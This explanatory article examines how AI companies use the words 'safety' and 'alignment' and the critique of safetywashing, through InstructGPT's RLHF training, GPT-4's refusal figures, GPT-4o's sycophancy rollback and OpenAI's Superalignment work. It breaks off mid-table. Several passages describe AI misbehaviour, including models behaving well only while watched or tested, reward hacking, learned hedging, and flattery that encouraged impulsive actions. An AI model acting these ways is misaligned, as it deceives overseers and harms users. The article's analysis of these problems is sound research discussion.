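# How AI companies use the words "safety" and "alignment" in public, and what that does to perceived progress

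## What alignment and safety mean, and what safetywashing is

AI companies publish a lot about "safety" and "alignment". The two words cover work as different as training a chatbot to be polite and accurate, blocking requests for weapons instructions, protecting a model's files from theft, and studying how people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Since 2022, some researchers have complained that companies present progress on the easier kinds of work as progress on the hardest, or that the public understands it that way. They call this safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing. Others answer that the kinds of work overlap, and that making current models less harmful is safety work in the ordinary sense of the word.

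Part of this dispute concerns facts about models and part of it concerns vocabulary. Neither word has ever had one agreed meaning.

### Alignment

The older term is the control problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do", where a superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains his framing. Anyone who delegates work faces a principal-agent problem, because the person doing the work may have different interests from the person who ordered it. The sponsor of an AI project has this problem with the developers, and the developers have it with the machine they build. Bostrom sorted the remedies into two groups. Capability control limits what the system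 can do, for instance by isolating it from the outside world, withholding information from it, or setting hidden tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes what the system tries to do.

"Alignment" concerns a system's motivation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used "value alignment" to mean that a machine's objectives should match human values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Both usages are broad because they include the question of what is good for people.

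Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), under which a system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. A human assistant who goes out to buy apples in the mistaken belief that the employer likes them is still aligned, because the assistant is trying to please the employer. The definition concerns motives, and Christiano wrote that more knowledge or skill makes an assistant better but not more aligned. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he described the stereotypical misaligned system as one that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

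Christiano also separated alignment from the control problem, which is how to cope with an AI that may have different preferences from its operator. Alignment is one approach to that problem, and it works by avoiding the difference in preferences. Locking the system in a very secure box would be another approach, but it would leave the system as misaligned as before. Christiano called his definition of alignment extremely imprecise, because nobody knew quite what "trying" or "wanting" should mean for a machine-learning system.

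When a company announces that a model gives fewer wrong answers, the model may know more, or training may have made it readier to say what it knows. Only the second is a gain in alignment on Christiano's definition, but the two look the same to a user. The definition also has no threshold of capability, so it applies to a modest chatbot as much as to a superintelligence. In 2022, OpenAI called its InstructGPT models better aligned because they followed instructions. The narrow definition partly justified that claim, but the claim did not represent progress on the control problem. Companies have since stretched the word slightly further, to cover good behaviour measured in tests.

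Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Christiano worried in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* that companies would present very cautious chatbots as the great successes of alignment, and that annoyed users would then equate the whole problem with "making AI systems inoffensive". He feared a backlash, which is almost the opposite of false reassurance, but the same confusion would produce both. One reader replied that alignment had already turned into forcing the correct politics on AI without anyone noticing.

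### Safety

"Safety" is an even looser term. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how devices built into AI chips might enforce international rules, calls the safety of models "a broad and nebulous concept". States disagree, among themselves and internally, about whether it covers bias or misinformation, but there is relatively more agreement that losing control of a powerful system would be bad. Companies commonly use the word in at least four senses.

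| Sense of "safety" | What a failure looks like | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | A hateful reply, or encouragement of self-harm | Share of replies that raters or filters flag |
| Resistance to misuse | A user obtains real help with a weapon or a fraud | Tests of dangerous skills; attempts to talk the model out of its refusals |
| Security | An outsider steals the model or tampers with its training data | Simulated attacks on the company's systems |
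| Prevention of loss of control | The system pursues ends its operators do not want, and they cannot stop it | Tests for deception or sabotage; no accepted measure exists for systems more capable than the testers |

A good result in one row is little evidence about the others. For example, *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reviews test material in languages for which little exists, and finds "safety" used for offensive content, for jailbreaks (tricks that make a model produce what its makers trained it to refuse), and for the conduct of models that act through software tools. A well-made Kiswahili test of how models use tools can leave the other two untested. Someone who concluded from it that Kiswahili safety had been evaluated would be wrong, even though nobody had misled them.

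Some companies do distinguish between kinds of risk. NAVER, the South Korean internet company, divides the risks in its framework into "loss of control", which it defines as severe disempowerment of the human species, and "misuse", such as the development of biochemical weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faulted NAVER for leaving out nuclear and radiological risks and for not breaking loss of control down further. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats misuse separately and describes two kinds of safety case for it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause harm in a given setting. An inability case relies on tests which indicate that the model lacks the skill to do serious damage. It holds only for the model that the developer tested, because the next model may have that skill.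 A control case relies on safeguards around a model that has the skill. "Control" here means measures against ill-intentioned users, so readers need to check even this word in context.

The boundary between safety and security is also unclear. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, which seems to exclude deliberate attacks. But its list of safety concerns ranges from robustness under unfamiliar conditions to threats to human existence. The paper suggests that "safety" came to mean nearly everything partly because threats to human existence are so serious.

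Some philosophers defend a broad use of "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision, a leak of private data or a catastrophe. They object to reserving the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, partly because the way a field is defined determines who counts as an expert and who is heard in politics. If they are right, a company that calls its work against hateful replies "safety" is using the word correctly. However, their argument is about what the work aims to do. It gives no reason to think that success against one harm leads to success against another, which is the question in most disputes about safetywashing.

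### Why control is harder than good answers

Response quality is how useful, truthful, polite and harmless a model's answers are to readers. It is difficult to get right, but a company can improve it by asking readers to judge the answers and training the model on their judgments. The conditions that make this method work don't hold in the control problem.

The human judge is the first part of training on human ratings to fail. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this training is useful because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. Someone who can't write a decent summary of a court judgment can still read two and pick the better. This advantage shrinks as the work gets harder. A reviewer who receives fifty thousand lines of unfamiliar code, or a proof beyond their training, can judge only whether it looks right, so a model trained on those ratings learns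 to produce work that looks right. Researchers have proposed ways around this problem, known as scalable oversight. In one of them, debate, a second AI system attacks the first system's answer and a human judges which made the better case. But as supervision gets harder, so does checking whether it has removed the unwanted behaviour.

Even if testers can judge every answer, they see only how the model behaves in a test. Bostrom held that observing a system's behaviour could not settle whether it was safe, since a system with aims of its own would have reason to behave well for as long as people could switch it off. Many researchers share a version of this doubt, particularly about models that act for long stretches without supervision. Test results can mislead even when a model isn't scheming. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and if training has merely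 taught a model to take extra care in test-like situations, its score will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

Developers report such tests in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its capabilities, safety results and known faults. Many now add evidence from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Testers can search that text for a plan to cheat or a remark about being tested. This is useful, but the written reasoning may leave out what actually produced the answer. Interpretability research tries to understand a model by examining its internal computations rather than its behaviour.

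When a reader asked Christiano how he would judge whether GPT-4 might kill everyone, he first asked whether the model could take over if it tried. If it might be able to, and its training could plausibly lead it to try, he would ask the developers which experiments they had run and how likely those experiments were to catch the problem. For GPT-4, he thought the main point was that the model was too weak. A clean safety record can reflect weakness as easily as good motives, and if it reflects weakness, it becomes less reassuring with each more capable model.

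The last difficulty is that companies can't learn from some failures after they happen. Early ChatGPT invented facts and often defended them when users objected. This was embarrassing, but OpenAI could work on it using millions of examples. An irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction would leave no chance to retrain. The possibility of such a catastrophe is Christiano's chief reason for working on alignment, and in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* he put the total risk at around 10–20%.

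Sceptics have mostly attacked this last point. The writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, called the whole matter an engineering problem and said that if people dislike what an AI does, they will reprogram it. Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, thought it neglected the option of pulling the plug, at the power station if necessary. *Don't worry about superintelligence* argues that it is rational to assume a solution will come, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. If operators can always correct a system in time, the control problem becomes more like ordinary product repair. But Kelly and Clegg both assume that operators will notice when something needs correcting, and the first two difficulties are reasons to doubt that.

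Response quality is still relevant. Christiano counts ChatGPT's fabrications as real misalignment, because its designers did not want them, and he sees current models as a way to try out techniques. A method that stops a model from lying about things people can check might also work for things they cannot check, but that has to be tested separately.

### Where "safetywashing" comes from

The word "safetywashing" entered wide use among alignment researchers in July 2022, through a short post on the forum LessWrong. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) begins with a butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. Scholl wrote that Chevron spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. He expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people in AI would likewise have a reason to portray their projects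 as better for alignment than they were.

Scholl's only example, and so the founding example of safetywashing, was a newly launched company that wanted to train AI models to operate every API in the world (an API is the interface through which one program gives instructions to another). The company described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood its reasoning, the product would collect feedback about people's preferences and help AI systems to act in the physical world as people often wished they could. He guessed that the project did more harm than good to the prospects of safe general intelligence, but allowed that he might be missing something. He did not name the company, and he said in a footnote that he had talked to nobody there and knew only the text of its website.

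Scholl was also less harsh than many who later used the term. In his sense, washing can occur alongside real benefits. He thought that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, a common example of greenwashing, probably helped the environment a little on balance, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely cared.

The term was not quite new. A commenter on the post recalled hearing it often while working in AI ethics in 2018, along with the related term "ethics-washing". Other comments raised most of the questions that people have since asked about the word. One reader, who had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, said that safetywashing also leads sincere people to believe they are contributing when they are not. Another doubted that an intelligent person would be taken in by the API argument, and expected safetywashing to work mainly on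 politicians, inattentive people, and researchers with an uneasy conscience. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, recommended a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of human extinction. A reader predicted that such forms would become a formality and increase safetywashing, since researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel obliged to say something. One of Hendrycks's staff replied that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to criticize. Both arguments also apply to system cards.

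Some months later a second post, *Beware safety-washing*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning about evidence. It defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this is not so. It lists the forms this might take:

- choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient and concentrating on that;
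- talking of "safety" when the subject is really something else the public wants, such as unbiased and inoffensive answers;
- setting up a safety team and showing it to the press while giving it little power;
- promoting the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

The post predicts that safetywashing will make terms lose their meaning, lead people to work for or invest in companies they would otherwise avoid, make the public feel safer than it should, and remove companies' incentive to earn credit they can get for nothing. These mechanisms are plausible, but the post offers no measurements from AI for any of them, and its author says there was no time for a careful report. Forum users particularly disputed the claim about a false sense of security. Under another post, *Public facing censorship is safety theater*, which objected to content filters on publicly available AI systems, one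 commenter doubted that public perception works that way. He asked who thinks an image generator is safe but would change their mind after seeing it produce a violent picture.

### The objection to the label

The best early criticism of the term "safety-washing" came from a commenter on *Beware safety-washing*. The commenter argued that outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of animals, but not whether its approach to AI safety is correct, because nobody knows what the correct approach is. The commenter also thought that making present systems unbiased and not hateful was highly relevant to safety, because developers who want harmless AI in the future should learn to make it harmless now. The term might therefore become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of the best approach.

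The post's author conceded much of this but distinguished between three developers who work on sexist output. The first does it to learn how to keep a powerful system from killing people, and the second because sexism is bad. The third finds the safety problem too hard, so works on sexism instead and calls that "safety". The author said that all three might make the same product, but only the third is likely to confuse people. The commenter then described a fourth developer, who has examined the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, finds them weak, and works on more immediate dangers out of conviction. This developer would be right to claim to be making AI safer, but could still be accused of safetywashing. Both the author and the commenter welcomed "existential safety" as a more specific term for safety from extinction. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had also urged its use in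 a comment on Scholl's post.

The fourth developer shows why an accusation of safetywashing should distinguish between deliberate deception, convenient ambiguity and honest disagreement. In deliberate deception, a company publishes a statement it knows is false or misleading. To establish this, a critic needs evidence of what the company knew, such as an internal document that contradicts the public one. Convenient ambiguity is far more common. Each sentence is true on some reading, but the audience takes it on a more comforting one, and the company has no commercial reason to correct them. This can happen without anyone planning it, as when a research team uses "alignment" in its technical sense, a press office shortens the paragraph, and a newspaper shortens it again. In honest disagreement, the words are clear enough, but the parties disagree about whether today's methods will carry over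 to stronger systems, or how likely a loss of control is.

*Beware safety-washing* describes degrees of washing, taken from a Forbes article about AI ethics: some people do it out of ignorance, some have let good motives slip, some spin the truth, and some brazenly lie. Researchers still disagree about whether the word "safetywashing" implies intent. Some take it as an attack on the character of colleagues they know to be sincere. Others reply that most greenwashing isn't conscious scheming either, and that people with large financial incentives rationalise what they do. The more workable definition of safetywashing is presenting a product, company or research result as contributing more to safety than it does, whether or not the person presenting it is sincere.

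That still leaves somebody to establish how much the thing contributes. Four questions make the job manageable for any particular announcement.

1. What did the company claim? The exact words matter, and so does their form. "Our safest model yet" is a relative claim, which ranks one model against others and sets no absolute level of safety.
2. What did anyone measure? The answer may be the preferences of paid raters, the score on a fixed set of test questions, the rate of bad conduct in simulated tasks, or nothing.
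3. What does the measurement imply about the control problem? It implies more if the testers could judge the work, if the model had no sign that it was in a test, and if the result did not depend on the model's being too weak to do harm.
4. What did the company itself concede? Many system cards contain frank admissions. A limitation that appears on page 90 of a system card and nowhere in the launch announcement is poor evidence of deception, since the company published it, and rather better evidence of convenient ambiguity.

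## InstructGPT, 2022: calling a model aligned because it follows instructions

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made a family of language models named InstructGPT the default for customers of its API. In the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI said that the new training was meant to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. All three adjectives were relative to GPT-3, the model that customers had used until then.

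GPT-3 was a low standard for following instructions. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word of text from the internet, and a plausible continuation of a request isn't always an answer to it. When researchers asked both models in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, but GPT-3 produced three more story assignments.

### How the training works

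In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) described how InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Researchers had first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later to improve summaries. Paul Christiano, whose narrow definition of alignment appears above, worked on those first experiments and on InstructGPT.

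The training had three steps. In the first, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to imitate those answers. This data set had about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some that the contractors wrote.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It gives each answer a single score, and training adjusts it to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

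$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{mean}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *a* is the answer the rater preferred, *b* is the answer the rater liked less, and *r* is the reward model's score. The researchers averaged over the pairs in each ranking and then over all the rankings. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, σ gives an 88% probability that the rater would choose it, and the loss for that pair is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13.

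This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every answer's score would leave the loss unchanged. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations. The reward model thus learns which of two answers people like better, but not whether either is good enough.

In the third step, the model from step one answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model to earn higher scores. No human needs to read these answers. The core of what the algorithm maximizes is:

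$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the current model gives answer *y*, divided by the probability that the step-one model gives it. The penalty grows as training raises this fraction, and β sets the penalty's strength. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so without the penalty the model would drift toward answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as overoptimization.

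### What the raters judged

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a test of spotting harmful and sensitive text. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the training data was in English. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such varied tasks. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons of model outputs.

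The researchers acknowledged that "alignment" had long been a vague and confusing term. They took it to mean acting as users intend, and in practice they looked for answers that were helpful, honest and harmless. Each criterion became narrower when they measured it. Raters judged helpfulness, but they had to guess what customers wanted because they had not written the prompts themselves. Honesty depends on whether a model says what it believes, but the researchers had no way to find out what it believed, so they measured whether its statements were true. For harmlessness, they first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The raters then looked for more specific faults, such as sexual content or language unsuitable for a customer assistant.

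These substitutions are sensible, and the paper states them openly. But they mean the evidence for "more aligned" was mostly about response quality, since nobody measured what the model was trying to do.

During training, the raters put helpfulness to the user first, even when a user asked for something harmful. But in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. So even in this fairly simple project, the model was trained on a reward that differed from the researchers' goal.

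### The results

In the best-known result, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written introduction with examples of the task, so better prompting could provide part of the benefit. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

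InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3, but the gains were uneven. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The other main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. In the introduction to the March paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they described the improvement as small but significant. In the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they changed "about twice as often" to "more often". In both versions, they thank two outside researchers for pointing out that automatic scoring had overstated the gains. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, the one in the headline result,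 was slightly less truthful on this test than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The toxicity results show most clearly that the training made the model more obedient, and that how harmless it was depended on its instructions. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased on two tests of social stereotypes. The text of the January announcement reported lower toxicity without mentioning the respectful prompt, though it warned that a model that follows instructions may be easier to misuse. In a footnote, OpenAI added that InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3 at avoiding sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups or encouragement of abuse, all of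 which were rare in both models.

The last result is the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that alignment training causes. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by also rewarding the model for predicting ordinary text of the kind that GPT-3 had trained on, but some deficits remained. The final training of the largest model used only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues called this good news for alignment, because developers may not adopt a method that makes models worse or much more expensive. But they had measured the tax only for training a model to follow instructions, and it might be far larger for keeping control of a system that is more capable than its supervisors.

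### Whose preferences, and which problem

The paper's section "Who are we aligning to?" is franker than most later company writing on the subject. The model reflected the preferences of the contractors, of the OpenAI researchers who wrote their instructions and answered their questions, and of the OpenAI customers whose prompts made up much of the data. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so the group was skewed towards people in the company's own networks. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once. They also noted that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.

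"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, described its models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". It said that perhaps their greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. It left training a model to refuse for future work.

The longer version of the InstructGPT paper also states that working on current models had a disadvantage, because the researchers were "not directly facing" the control problems that arise only with superhuman systems. The shorter conference version keeps the argument for working on current models but has no such sentence in its main text. Conference papers have strict page limits, so the omission may not be significant, but it shows how easily a qualification can be lost while the claim remains.

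The InstructGPT announcement itself described the models as far from fully aligned or safe. Given such admissions, deliberate deception is a poor explanation for the wording. The choice to call this work "alignment" at all is still open to criticism.

### The criticism of the word

Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, argued in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". She observed that companies have long asked focus groups which version of a product they prefer, and called this the original reinforcement learning with human feedback. Such feedback can help a company make a chatbot that people will pay for, but preventing a catastrophe is a different problem. Dai found it too convenient that the main lines of alignment research were also so good for products.

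She also objected on technical grounds that a reward model learns what helpful, honest and harmless answers sound like, so the training produces a chatbot that sounds good, whether or not it is. InstructGPT's mistakes lend this some support. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed them to experts. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, though the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that the raters, whom they had told to reward humility, had rewarded hedging instead, and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

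Dai's argument from incentives is weaker than her technical one, because a profitable method can still help with a harder problem. She acknowledged that these methods might reduce some concrete harms, and she did not want the companies to stop the research. But she gave a good reason to ask for separate evidence of long-term benefit, since the methods could succeed commercially without providing any.

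*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher in existential safety, traces how the meaning of "alignment" changed. In its example, a GPT-3 user types a list of English fruits with their French names, ends it with "Apple", and gets "Pomme". GPT-3 could already translate, but users had to know how to set up the list. Alignment techniques turned it into a product that didn't require this skill. AI researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, whereas it had previously meant getting them to *want* to do it.

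The essay separates alignment from assurance, which is knowing whether the attempt to align a system has worked. The writer argues that when a company calls a model aligned, it means that the model appears to the company to be aligned. This describes InstructGPT, because the evidence for its alignment was a set of ratings and test scores. The writer also thinks that all the common confusions about the word "alignment" make the situation look better than it is.

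In December 2022, Christiano had the opposite worry, that people annoyed by inoffensive chatbots would turn against alignment. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, he separated the technical ability to steer a system from the choice of where to steer it. If alignment succeeded, each developer could decide for itself whether its models produce sexual content or discuss politics. He did not claim that any company was choosing badly. One reader suggested that OpenAI should state prominently in ChatGPT that it was aligned to OpenAI's selection of raters, so that annoyed users would blame the company rather than the idea of steering a model. OpenAI had already written almost exactly that in the InstructGPT paper, but few of those users would see it there.

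### The case for calling it alignment

The best defence of calling InstructGPT aligned is that OpenAI narrowed the gap between what GPT-3 could do and what its operators got from it, without adding much capability. GPT-3 could do many tasks that it would not do on request, which is a real alignment problem, if a mild one. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and the training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training. By Christiano's definition, this is close to a pure gain in alignment.

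Ouyang and colleagues added that researchers could now try alignment techniques on a system with real customers, see where they failed, and improve them, whereas much earlier alignment research had been theory or experiments in small artificial worlds. They also called RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. One of these is debate, described in the previous section, which still needs a human judge whose verdicts can train a model. An OpenAI team that included several of the same researchers had already used RLHF to train models to summarize whole books, a task whose results are hard for people to check directly.

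The paper also has a little evidence that the training carried over to tasks the raters had not seen. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its training data. If models learn to follow instructions even on tasks that nobody supervised, people may not need to check everything a future system does. However, the researchers did not measure this ability systematically. They chose the published prompts to illustrate it, and InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages.

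In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Stephen Casper accepted Christiano's warning about a backlash but objected to treating existential safety as a separate field from work on today's systems. Christiano was particularly interested in training current models to be honest. He expected this to become harder and more important once people could no longer check what the systems told them.

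Most of the disagreement is about whether success on work that people can judge carries over to work that they can't. InstructGPT provides almost no evidence on this, because OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip any item they lacked the expertise to evaluate. That was the right instruction for collecting good data, but it removed the cases that make the control problem hard. The code and foreign-language results don't provide this evidence either. The raters had seen few such tasks, but a programmer or a French speaker could have checked the answers easily.

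It is therefore reasonable to call RLHF a building block, as long as nobody takes it for a complete solution. RLHF needs reliable judgments, which proposals such as debate would have to supply, and InstructGPT did not test any of those proposals. Incentives also make it tempting to credit RLHF with more than it contributes. *What just happened?*, a critical essay on the field, points out that the future could go in so many ways that researchers can nearly always imagine one in which their own project helps. It argues that this led to extremely motivated reasoning inside AI companies about work labeled as alignment.

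### GPT-4: from obeying to refusing

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. Its main figure was that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for content that OpenAI's rules disallowed. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely to give factual answers in its internal tests.

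In fourteen months, OpenAI went from calling InstructGPT more aligned because it did what users asked to calling GPT-4 more aligned partly because it refused some requests. Both uses fit a definition that mentions what "developers or users" intend, but when developers and users want different things, a refusal serves the developer. OpenAI had already described reliable refusal as an open research problem in 2022. During GPT-4's training, it gave the model extra reward for refusing harmful requests, and also for answering harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would be useless.

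The 82% describes GPT-4's resistance to misuse relative to GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests. If GPT-3.5 had complied with 50 of 100 such requests, GPT-4 would comply with nine, and if GPT-3.5 had complied with ten, GPT-4 would comply with about two. The percentage also depends on which requests OpenAI tried, and the company acknowledged that users could still get around the refusals with jailbreaks.

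A model's refusal rate is weak evidence about whether people could lose control of it. In the comments on *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, Christiano wrote that for a model capable enough to take over, he would check whether it ever switched abruptly to new kinds of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. A model could make that switch even if it refused every request for a bomb recipe.

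### GPT-4o: when approval made the model worse

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May, the company said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI judged that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update rewarded what people approved of in the moment, so the model produced more of it. The same mechanism had probably produced InstructGPT's hedging, but this time the raters were the users themselves, some of whom were in distress when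 they started the conversation.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the fault. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the technical name for this flattery, and released the model anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

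Both sides can cite the episode. It shows the feedback loop that Ouyang and colleagues had praised: real users exposed a failure, and OpenAI withdrew the model and changed its tests. It also shows that higher approval can accompany worse behaviour, which is the central worry about applying RLHF to work that people cannot judge. OpenAI responded within days because flattery is easy to see once enough people compare their conversations. Hidden errors in long code, or in advice that nobody is qualified to check, could go unnoticed for much longer while users kept approving of the answers.

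## Superalignment and the pause pledge, 2023 to 2026: promises about the unsolved problem

RLHF needs people who can tell good answers from bad ones. In July 2023, four months after launching GPT-4, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist. They wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so the company's existing alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". They also wrote that OpenAI had no way to steer such a system or prevent it from "going rogue".

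With InstructGPT, OpenAI had used "alignment" for work on response quality. In the Superalignment announcement, it named the control problem, called it unsolved, and listed its work on the safety of ChatGPT separately. It also set a deadline and promised a budget. Promises can also mislead readers about progress if they assume that an announced effort is under way.

### What OpenAI promised

Sutskever and Leike were to lead a new team, Superalignment, that aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI called this goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. In a footnote, it added that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety community, which is a demanding standard because outsiders would judge whether it was met.

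The team planned to align superintelligence indirectly, by building an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, running it on vast amounts of computing power, and using it to align more capable successors. To trust that first system, the researchers would need a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to judge, as well as automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal computations. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models and check that their methods detected the misalignment.

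In an interview that year, IEEE Spectrum's *OpenAI's Moonshot*, Leike said he would not call ChatGPT aligned. He placed it somewhere in the middle of a spectrum, since it was often useful but still invented facts and could be jailbroken. Other groups at OpenAI worked on those faults, while his team was mainly concerned with systems smart enough to disempower humanity.

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means the processing power of specialized chips. The 20% was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount was fixed. It was promised to the problem as a whole, and OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, with Superalignment as its main bet. IEEE Spectrum reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of its total computing power. OpenAI was growing fast, and if its compute quadrupled, the promised amount would be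 only 5% of the new total. The reported version made the promise sound bigger than it was, although OpenAI had published the exact wording.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The team published its main experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023. Nobody had a superhuman model to test, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They wanted to know whether the large model would learn the intended task or merely copy the small model's mistakes. They had some reason for hope, because a large model may already be able to do a task from its original training, so the small model only has to draw out that ability.

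For each task, the researchers first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some errors. They then trained the large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

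Suppose the small model gets 60% of test items right, and the large model gets 90% right after training on correct labels. If the large model gets 75% right after training on the small model's labels instead, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. PGR would be 0% if the large model only matched the small model's 60%, and 100% if it reached 90%. PGR is a relative measure and sets no absolute level of accuracy. It would also be 50% if the small model scored 60%, the large model trained on its labels scored 62%, and the large model trained on correct labels scored 64%, although a model that is right 62% of the time is not much use.

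The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of the best added method |
|---|---|---|
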